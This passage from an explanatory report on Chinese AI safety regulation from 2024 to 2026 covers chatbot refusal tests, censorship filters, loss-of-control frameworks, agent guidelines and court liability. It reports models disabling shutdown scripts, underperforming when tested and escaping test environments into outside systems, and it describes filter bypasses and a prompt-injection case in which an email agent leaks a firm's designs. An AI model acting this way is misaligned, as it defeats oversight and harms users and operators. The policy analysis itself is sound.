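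Suppose Moonshot writes the minimum of 500 questions that Kimi should refuse and asks all of them. Kimi must refuse at least 95% of them, or 475, so it may answer up to 25. If Moonshot instead asks a sample of 300, the minimum, Kimi may answer up to 15.

The wrong answers can also all concern one subject. The bank needs only 20 questions for each risk. Suppose Moonshot put 20 questions about weapons under "other content prohibited by laws", and Kimi answers all of them but refuses the other 480. Its refusal rate is 480 out of 500, or 96%, so it passes. A random sample of 300 would include about 12 of the 20 on average, below the limit of 15, and Kimi would pass about 19 times out of 20. The standard sets a pass mark only for the whole test, so a model that does well on other subjects can pass even if it fails every question on the most dangerous one.

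The general test of answers is more lenient still. It has 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 90%, so a model can pass even if 100 of its answers contain one of the 31 risks.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that Kimi could withstand Mindgard's attack. If the questions in the bank are plainly worded, a pass shows only that the model recognises plainly worded requests. To measure resistance to disguised requests, testers would have to rewrite questions that the model already refuses, each in many ways, and count how many of the questions it answers in at least one version. The standard requires only a refusal rate like the one Moonshot cited to Mindgard, not this count.

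China Media Project obtained dangerous instructions from models made by DeepSeek and Alibaba, two companies that helped to draft the national standard. It disguised its requests with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier.

### How officials tested models in 2024

The best account of the approval process is a Financial Times report of July 2024, which describes the system in its first year, before the national standard existed. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces long passages from it. The CAC required companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI, to take part in a review. Officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. They also examined training data and safety procedures, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with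 socialist values*, a summary of the same report.

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special CAC team came to the office and did the audit in its conference room. The company failed the first time without learning clearly why, asked its competitors for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. So in 2024 officials also tested models and were willing to fail them, although the technical document alone might suggest that companies only tested their own models.

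The checks were largely political. A laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1%. GPT-4o had been trained to refuse help with weapons, so its low score probably reflects its answers on Chinese politics more than its answers on weapons. In Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), a reader quotes one of Fudan's questions, about how to criticise the economic policies of "a certain large Asian country". The question avoids naming China, so the testers evidently knew that people phrase forbidden questions indirectly. Somebody could have applied the same idea to questions about pathogens.

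The inspections may also have had little effect after launch. A developer at a Shanghai internet company complained that models had to answer sensitive questions during the tests but that nobody paid attention once they were live, according to Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, another summary. Some companies then blocked whole topics. Industry insiders cited Kimi, which rejected most questions about Xi.

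Moonshot had been through a state review about two years before Mindgard wrote to it, but that review covered a much older model. After an important update, the standard requires only that the company have a procedure for another in-house assessment. If regulators treat a new generation of Kimi as an update to an approved service, Moonshot could assess it itself.

### Where the chatbots block a question

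*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* is a paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They looked for the service filters that Chinese chatbots use to block forbidden content. By 2024 China had approved 188 language model providers, and the researchers picked five well-known services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

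Researchers wrote 80 sensitive questions with the help of three experts on Chinese information controls, and put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked each service all 240 versions five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. A program typed the questions into the website as a person would, while the researchers decrypted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers so they could compare what the server sent with what appeared on the screen.

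The services stopped conversations at three stages:

- at input, when the filter rejects the question before the model starts to answer;
- around the web search, when the service has begun or finished looking for sources but has not yet sent any of an answer;
- at output, when the model is already writing and the filter cuts it off or replaces the text with an error message.

Qwen provided a clear example of the last kind. When asked who leads China, the model wrote a short, accurate reply naming Xi Jinping. The reply reached the user's computer, but the page displayed a warning about inappropriate content instead. A separate program had suppressed the reply, even though the model had not refused to answer.

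Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Over all five rounds, Kimi blocked questions 384 times: 203 at output, 121 after a search and 60 at input. Moonshot therefore had a working system in 2025 for stopping an answer partway through. The study does not show whether that system also screened for dangerous biology, because the questions were chosen to trigger political censorship.

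The input filters were more consistent than the output filters. At four of the five services, including Kimi, the input filters blocked the same questions in every round. Of the 349 questions blocked at output, only 29 were blocked all five times, partly because a model words its answer differently each time and may not use a phrase that triggers the filter. Ablove and colleagues then tried to get around the filters by altering sensitive words or asking the model to phrase its answer differently, and they succeeded with every question that an input or output filter had blocked. The filters covered the subjects that Chinese companies have the strongest legal reasons to control, so a filter for weapons is unlikely to have been harder to get around.

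The researchers also noted that the open versions of these models come without the filters. Woo (2025) similarly reports, in the Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, though some remained in the models themselves.

The standard helps explain this division. Its general test applies to the model's output before any other program has processed it, so a company cannot pass by relying on a filter alone and has to train some of the required behaviour into the weights. But the pass mark is 90%, while the interim measures forbid illegal content outright, so the company has to catch the rest with filters on its own servers. This arrangement is reasonable for a chatbot that people can use only through the company. People who use an open-weight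 model elsewhere get only the safeguards trained into the weights, which the standard allows to fail one time in ten.

The rules seem to have had some benefits. Researchers outside China told the Journal that Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography than American ones and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment added that Chinese chatbots can be easier to jailbreak in English. This may be partly because a company with mostly Chinese users can meet the standard's language requirement with only a few English questions.

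### A new benchmark in July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, a state institute led by the industry ministry, invited companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the institute considered current frameworks inadequate for complex safety problems and wanted a standardised platform to help companies comply. The institute had also helped draft the 2025 standard.

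The benchmark is to measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated fuzzing, in which a program sends a system many altered or unexpected inputs to see which make it fail. The failures it targets include invented facts, data leaks and jailbreaks. Fuzzing could catch failures that the standard's question banks miss, because a program can rephrase a question thousands of times and record whether the model ever answers it.

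Applications were due on 14 July, two days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so the benchmark came too late for that model. It might also have missed the fault that Mindgard found. The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the 2025 standard, so the institute has most likely adopted the same list. If so, its testers would try to break a model's refusals on subversion, discrimination and trade secrets, but would have no instruction to ask about biological weapons.

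## How loss of control entered Chinese policy, 2024 to 2026

TC260, the committee that wrote the chatbot tests, has also published a framework on the risks of AI every September since 2024. The first edition went far beyond banned speech, describing systems that escape human control and models that help people get knowledge about weapons. The committee's national standard on chatbots, issued in April 2025, dropped earlier warnings about malware and biological weapons. The second framework, published that September, covered weapons in more detail, but companies don't have to follow it.

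### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

The CAC scheduled the release of the first *AI Safety Governance Framework* for its cybersecurity week, on 9 September 2024. The framework sorts risks into three groups, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as biased training data or decisions nobody can explain. Application risks arise in use, for example when a deepfake misleads people or a malicious user learns about nuclear or biochemical weapons. Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and the electricity data centres consume.

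Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, appeared at the extreme end of the third group. The drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) treats this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework.

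The second edition followed on 15 September 2025 and described a scenario in which AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. If loss of control starts this way, regulators may see few early signs, so they need to have precautions ready beforehand. This edition also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC later posted an expert commentary on its website that explained the principle as a guard against risks to human survival and referred to AI "breaking loose".

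The passages on misuse also became more specific. Geopolitechs lists the spread of nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge among the more detailed examples in the 2025 edition. Both editions cover cyberattacks, and the first warned that AI could find and exploit software flaws automatically.

The 2025 edition set out more than 30 measures for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI. One is to restore an earlier version of a model when a new one misbehaves. The edition also lists kill switches among its technical measures. Neither method works on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

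None of this is law. The CAC's announcement called the 2025 edition a technical document of TC260, which places it below even a recommended national standard. China Daily (2024) reported that TC260 had described the first edition as "technical guidance". In a television interview, CCTV's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the third edition a yardstick that regulators can use to measure a company, even though they cannot punish the company for ignoring it.

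The frameworks may still shape later rules. Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has not hurried to write new binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. Geopolitechs also regards the first edition as groundwork for more detailed regulation. But the chatbot standard, which also began as a TC260 technical document, shows that the tests may never cover a risk named at that stage.

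### Institutes that can advise but not compel

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary guidance for developers of the most capable models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it in July 2025. Neither is a regulator. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, and it sets two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further until the danger is under control.

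In tests published the same month, the laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. A developer applying the method to Kimi would have had to ask about pathogens before release, which the chatbot standard does not require.

The Shanghai laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA's launch in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name uses the word for "network", which is more accurate than "association" because CnAISDA links existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy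 of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

CnAISDA can represent China in talks with foreign institutes, advise the government and give its experts a platform. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it was set up to test frontier models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Some of its members do test models, for example by checking whether they will give advice on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. If Mindgard had written to CnAISDA instead of to Moonshot, the association could have asked a member to examine Kimi, but it has no evident power to make Moonshot cooperate or to delay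 a release.

At a meeting CnAISDA hosted in Shanghai in July 2025, several of its members released a set of safety commitments for companies that built on an industry pledge from 2024. The new version added a commitment to prevent risks from frontier AI, according to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry, said it would work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing.

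The association's diplomatic role may be shrinking. Geopolitechs expected the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body based in China, to replace it as the country's main channel for AI safety diplomacy. China launched the organization in Shanghai in 2026.

Individual scientists have been more direct about biology than the regulators. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other foreign researchers in London. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that they signed a statement calling on countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the spread of technology for biological misuse. The signatories expected that groups with limited skills could use some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The statement does not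 commit Beijing to anything, but academics are one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, according to Singer and colleagues, who also thought that a 2025 speech by Xi might reflect the CnAISDA group's influence.

### Xi's speech and the third framework

In his Shanghai speech promoting open-source AI on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". He also told the authorities to pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks. Both terms come from the risk classification of TC260, a technical committee. In its next framework, TC260 repeated the call for human control and promised to answer four questions Xi had raised in the speech, such as how to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions.

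A week after the speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a commentary by Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which argued that loss of control had become a real risk. Its example was the OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong blamed the American preference for letting the market lead. That explanation looked weaker in August, when Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not go on to attack anyone.

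TC260 published the third framework on 14 September, two days after Mindgard's blog post. This is the updated risk framework that foreign newspapers reported that month. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits it to the Chinese government. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), more precisely credits it to TC260, which issued it under the CAC's guidance after drafting it with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC data centre, other research institutes and companies. It therefore has no more legal force than the earlier editions.

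Much of the new material concerns agents, but the treatment of loss of control changed as well. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the preface describes AI that has begun to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and urges vigilance about whether its progress will outrun human prediction and control. The opening statement of principles calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks. A separate box then describes conduct that industry reports attribute to particular models:

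- a model told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with its task;
- a model that noticed it was being tested performed worse on purpose, or hid what it had done, to get a more favourable result;
- a model broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score.

The last example closely matches the Hugging Face break-in. The new edition lists all three under inherent risks, next to invented facts and biased data. It still lists AI escaping human control under derivative risks, as the first edition did, but it also treats early forms of this as defects in existing models. A regulator could test for such defects today, but could not have tested for the self-aware machine in the 2024 text.

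TC260 gives cyberattacks a separate heading. It warns that attackers can now launch complex operations by describing them in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail against them. It also warns that, even without a malicious user, an agent may decide by itself to attack another system to finish a legitimate task.

In the passage closest to the Kimi case, TC260 writes that open models' safeguards can be removed, weakened or bypassed, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also warns of jailbreaks. The committee almost certainly wrote this before Mindgard published, so it already understood the weakness. It criticises closed models in the same paragraph, because the companies that make them set the rules alone and outsiders find those rules hard to inspect.

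Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing of safeguards, as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported five days after Mindgard's disclosure. Mindgard, working from Britain, had just done such testing without being invited to. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. The second and third layers would have given someone other than Moonshot a chance to find the fault, but the framework cannot require any of the three.

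Foreign observers mostly took the new edition as a sign of shared concern. Gabriel Wagner told The Guardian that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Chinese government had more common ground than people might assume. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which relays the interview, gives Wagner's affiliation as "Concordia University", probably meaning Concordia AI. If so, Wagner knows the Chinese documents well but also works for an organisation that promotes this kind of common ground. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, however, thought neither government appeared ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

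### Plans for a law and a warning in *Qiushi*

A binding rule on catastrophic risk would most naturally come in a general AI law, which China has discussed for years. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. But in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation.

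On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, went further and said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). The effect on a company like Moonshot depends on whether those standards cover the publication of model weights. If so, they could close the largest gap in the existing rules, but standards that start with the launch of a service will mostly repeat the 2023 measures. State media already say a company's duties under the third framework start at the design stage.

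Two weeks later *Qiushi* printed the strongest warning so far. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations, and that the result might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*.

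*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution: readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, some Chinese readers understand the key term as a looser "intelligence burst", and the essay does not ask anyone to slow down.

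The essay's proposals are milder than its diagnosis. Qing Yuan wants red lines and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but also room for industry to experiment. Because the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan recommends starting international work on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. That may be a realistic way to build trust, but it delays cooperation on the risk that Qing Yuan considers most alarming.

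The essay's passage on disclosing flaws in AI models applies more directly to Kimi. It criticizes the lack of common international standards for reporting and disclosing these flaws, and says that a single defect in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026 while the response lagged. A shared procedure might have required Moonshot to answer Mindgard in July.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

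The Chinese documents use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security means protection from enemies. China Daily described the first framework as covering AI "security" and the third as covering AI "safety", although the Chinese title had not changed. A reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether it refers to loss of control over a model, hacking or political dissent.

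Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that official uses of *anquan* have begun to include international concerns, especially about threats to human existence. Scott Singer, also at Carnegie, said the 2024 industry pledge showed "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. But Singer and colleagues suspected that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a role in international discussions, and noted that the association had not yet led to rigorous safety tests of Chinese models.

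China Media Project considers the apparent agreement misleading. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also contributed to the national standard on chatbots, so it interprets "safety" in the pledge according to that standard, which puts political security first. Its best evidence is a set of sample test questions written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism.

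The group then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes that help preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through a "democratization process". These answers show that political control shapes the models' output. They are weak evidence about whether the same companies also worry about biological weapons, since a developer can train a model to avoid both subjects. The overlap between signatories and drafters is also weak evidence, because a company can mean different things by *anquan* in a pledge on frontier risks and in a standard on chatbots.

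The 2026 documents considerably strengthen the Carnegie reading of official concern. A model that disables its own shutdown script has nothing to do with Taiwan, and a warning about human survival in the Party's own journal is hard to explain as a cover for censorship. But China Media Project's case rests on the tests companies must pass, which have not changed to match the new language. The third framework also keeps some of the older meaning. It counts foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, and it defines the harm of a jailbreak as the output of "illegal information", a category broad enough to cover both instructions for a biological weapon and a call for Taiwanese independence.

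## Rules for AI agents, 2026

Mindgard's second finding was that hackers could use a compromised Kimi K2.6 to run code on the computers behind the model. China's chatbot rules mostly cover what a model writes rather than actions like this. In 2026 the authorities published guidelines on agents, measures on human-like AI services and a court opinion on liability. Only the measures on human-like services bind companies directly, and they are the least relevant to agents.

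### From bad answers to bad actions

An agent can cause harm even when the text it writes is harmless. For example, it might email a contract to the wrong person with a polite and accurate covering note. Tests using the chatbot standard's question banks would not detect this harm, because it depends on who received the contract and whether the agent had permission to send it.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads it may carry it out. Unlike a jailbreak, this does not require a user who wants to misuse the model, and it can make an agent act against the interests of an honest user. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao lists prompt injection, password theft and leaks of company data among the dangers that researchers have found in open-source agent software.

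Small error rates also matter more for agents than for chatbots. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step job without a mistake only about 60% of the time. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it, but may learn of an agent's mistake only after money or a file is gone.

Responsibility is also harder to assign because one company may train the model, another may build the agent, and a third may connect the agent to its own systems. Zhao writes that China's earlier rules gave only limited guidance on agents.

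### The guidelines of May 2026

On 8 May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued their *Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*. The bilingual text published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, defines an agent as a system capable of autonomous "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Such a system does far more than a chatbot that only answers questions.

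The CAC explained its reasons in an official interview, translated in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Agents are highly autonomous and have extensive permissions, so they can leak private information, act without authorisation or get out of control. The same interview also mentions a government target for 2027, an adoption rate above 70% for new smart devices, agents and similar applications. The CAC therefore has to make agents safer while helping to spread them quickly.

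The guidelines describe safety, reliability and trustworthiness as "bottom-line requirements" at every stage from research to deployment. They also call for better models, more training data and common protocols for agents to work together. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), they set priorities for 19 areas of use, including energy, healthcare, the courts and banking. The university contrasts this top-down approach with the bottom-up framework for agents that Singapore published in January.

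The best-known safety provision concerns the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. Its original wording is weaker than the requirement for developers that The Straits Times describes. The provision appears under improving "toolchains", the software used to build and run agents, and calls for tools that detect abnormal behaviour and manipulated inputs. The Chinese sentence has no grammatical subject, so it does not specify whether the model's developer, the company that builds the agent or a security firm should do this. It also sets no deadline, test or penalty.

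The guidelines name four security risks:

- data poisoning, which can teach an agent to misbehave before anyone uses it;
- algorithm manipulation, which probably includes steering an agent with deceptive inputs;
- system vulnerabilities, the ordinary software flaws through which attackers get in;
- operational loss of control, when an agent does things its operator did not intend and cannot readily stop.

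The last of these is narrower than the loss of control in TC260's frameworks, which extends to machines that seek power. It would include an office assistant that keeps deleting files after its owner tells it to stop.

Users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This is workable when one agent asks one person to approve a payment, but much harder with the hundreds of agents that K2.6 can run at once. If 300 agents each ask for approval once every ten minutes, the user gets a request every two seconds and will soon approve them without reading them. Users then need a more selective form of control, such as approving dangerous actions and having a working way to stop the rest.

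The guidelines are an "opinion", a type of document Chinese ministries use to set policy, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them. Some of their contents may become binding later, since they support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. Until then, regulators would have to rely on existing laws. If an agent leaked data or produced illegal content, the CAC would most likely take the lead, and the industry ministry or the regulator of a particular sector might join it. DLA Piper lists warnings, suspension of a service or licence, blocking and blacklisting among the authorities' general powers.

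In July, TC260 added practical security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents. These are also voluntary, but they are much more specific about what a careful company should do.

### Companions and emotional dependence

The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Artificial Intelligence Interactive Services* have more legal force. The CAC and four other departments issued them on 10 April as Order No. 21, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking and speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in mainland China. An AI girlfriend or a virtual grandchild for a pensioner would qualify. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures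 do not cover customer service bots or other services without continuing emotional interaction.

Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) identifies emotional inducement as the central risk of human-like AI interaction. Providers must assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, warn them against excessive use, and step in when they show signs of addiction or extreme distress. They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners. According to DLA Piper, their "minor mode" must allow for time limits, parental controls and periodic reminders that the companion is not real.

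An AI companion that has no access to files can face stricter rules than an agent that has the password to a company's bank account. This makes sense if officials are thinking of the people who already use companions, especially children. The companion measures add little on Kimi, because they don't cover ordinary assistants and their content bans largely repeat those of 2023.

### Who pays when software causes harm

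On 7 September the Supreme People's Court told lower courts how to handle disputes over AI. Its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026) is a normative document for judges, with 24 articles that apply existing law and create no new offence or licence. Companies will still read it closely because it indicates when they are likely to lose a case.

Liability for harm caused through AI is based on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. The person harmed has to show that the defendant did something wrong, such as failing to take a reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, by contrast, the defendant may have to pay even if it was careful.

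The court treats AI built into physical products differently from generative AI. Sun Haoliang's *规则转译* (2026) explains that self-driving cars fall under product liability, where judges ask whether the product was defective and consider its ability to learn and how far the user controlled it. Sun places generative AI under a different regime because it mainly produces digital information and does not injure anyone directly. Agents fit this division badly. An agent that empties a bank account is pure software, but it causes the victim a direct loss without showing them any text they could have doubted.

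When judges decide whether a developer or provider was at fault, the opinion tells them to weigh:

- the setting in which people used the AI and its degree of autonomy;
- how transparent the technology was, and how much information people had about it;
- the possible risks and how widely they could spread;
- what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible.

They also consider how far the user could foresee and control the harm. According to Sun, these factors define each party's duty of care, meaning the precautions the law expects it to take.

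The opinion does not specify whether greater autonomy increases or reduces a developer's duty, but the argument that it increases the duty looks stronger. A company that lets its agent act without asking the user has taken control away from the user, and the opinion treats the user's control as a separate factor. The less the user could have done, the more a court should expect from the company that designed the permissions and could have added a stop. A developer could still argue that it was not careless, because it cannot foresee every decision of a highly autonomous agent.

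A December 2025 case suggests how much care may be enough to avoid liability. The Hangzhou Internet Court found a chatbot provider not liable for false information its model had made up. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the provider had used accuracy measures common in the industry and warned users about mistakes. But People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026) mentions another case in which a provider was liable after its AI invented criminal charges. Warnings also protect users of agents much less than users of chatbots, because an agent may send an email before the user can check it.

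Under the opinion, a person whose reputation or privacy is harmed by generated text can send the provider preliminary evidence and proof of identity, and the provider becomes liable if it does not then act promptly. A user who maliciously prompted the model to produce the text is also liable. A similar duty to respond seemed to be missing when Moonshot left Mindgard's emails unanswered. But the rule protects people whose own rights have been harmed, and advice on biological weapons harms no particular person until someone acts on it.

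Courts may excuse those who give away open-source code modules and disclose the modules' functions and safety risks, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University justified this in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026) by saying that the code is free and its authors cannot control what others do with it. The same reasoning could shield Moonshot from claims over downloaded copies of Kimi, but this defence is doubtful because the provision concerns code and appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property. Courts must also consider how restrictive the licence is, and K3's licence could count against Moonshot.

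### An agent with access to the company's email

Suppose an engineering firm in Suzhou connects a commercial AI agent to its mailbox to answer suppliers. A message arrives with a hidden instruction to forward the firm's latest designs to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction, and a competitor gets the designs.

Before this happened, the May guidelines encouraged the agent's makers to build tools for detecting manipulated inputs and abnormal behaviour. TC260's July guidelines were more useful to the firm. As DLA Piper summarises them, they advise choosing an agent that has audit logs and sandboxing (a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach) and runs on a large model already filed with the regulator. The firm should grant the fewest permissions the job requires. An agent that answers suppliers' questions about delivery dates doesn't need access to the design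 folder, and without that access the attack would have failed. The firm should also train staff about prompt injection and decide in advance which risky operations need confirmation.

Under the May guidelines, the user would make the final decision while the agent is working, and improper actions would be blocked. Both safeguards depend on the firm's preparations. If the firm has listed "sending attachments outside the company" as a risky operation, the agent stops and an employee sees the unfamiliar address. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to stop. TC260 also recommends auditing the interfaces the agent exposes and reviewing its long-term memory, where a hostile instruction could remain and cause a second leak.

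After the leak, the firm can only partly achieve the recovery that the May guidelines aim for. It can disconnect the agent and restore its settings, but it cannot retrieve the designs. It should be able to identify from the logs which message triggered the leak. If the firm retires the agent, TC260 advises wiping its data completely and revoking its credentials.

The court opinion matters once the firm demands compensation. The firm would have to show that the provider was at fault, for example because the provider had skipped a well-known defence and the agent followed instructions in strangers' emails. The provider would reply that the firm gave the agent access to everything and switched off confirmations. A judge could find that both were careless, and the contract between them might settle much of the dispute. If the files contained customers' personal data, the customers would have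 a stronger case than the firm, because the Personal Information Protection Law requires whoever handles such data to prove that it was not at fault.

The measures on human-like services do not apply at any stage, because the agent offers no emotional relationship. Under the rules in this example, the firm would face no automatic penalty for ignoring TC260's advice, but a court might treat the advice as evidence of what a careful company does.

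### Tests before release, and K3 Swarm

The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 left a test environment from Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Such incidents happen before or outside ordinary use, so rules on public services do not apply to them.

The May guidelines cover a developer's own testing in principle. They call for safety throughout research and development, and they list testing among the stages for which the industry needs better tools. But the principle does not specify how Moonshot should isolate a model during a test, who should monitor it or whom to inform if it escapes.

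Outside evaluators are in an even weaker position. The guidelines could not bind a British institute or an American security firm even if they were law. Chinese standards envisage outside bodies and researchers testing open models, according to The Straits Times. This gives evaluators a recognised role, but it does not guarantee them access or require companies to fix what they find.

China's new trial measures on AI ethics, issued in April, may cover more of the development process. Ethics reviews under the measures cover controllability, the choice of training data and the design of algorithms, all of which developers settle before a product exists. A review committee could use the measures to ask how a company contains its agents, but they address controllability only in general terms and do not set a containment standard.

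K3 Swarm would almost certainly count as an agent under the guidelines if, as its name suggests, it coordinates many agents that plan and carry out tasks. The guidelines list "group collaboration" among the abilities that developers should improve. It is less clear whether the weights alone would count, because a model file has no tools, lasting memory or permissions until somebody builds a system around it. The person who assembles a swarm from downloaded weights may therefore be the one who creates the agent.

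Classifying K3 Swarm as an agent would have done little to address Mindgard's finding about weapons. The guidelines' tools check for improper behaviour, such as an agent opening files without permission. A model can explain how to make a pathogen without taking any other action, so a monitor that checks only its actions would miss the answer.

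## Warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Beijing's answer

On 12 September 2026, the day Mindgard published its findings about Kimi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in developing the most capable AI. Researchers at Anthropic had warned publicly all week that AI could kill everyone, and the head of OpenAI soon endorsed the essay. By 14 September, China's foreign and commerce ministries had both rejected it. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China, so Beijing's reply was about trade and power as well as safety.

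### A resignation and an essay

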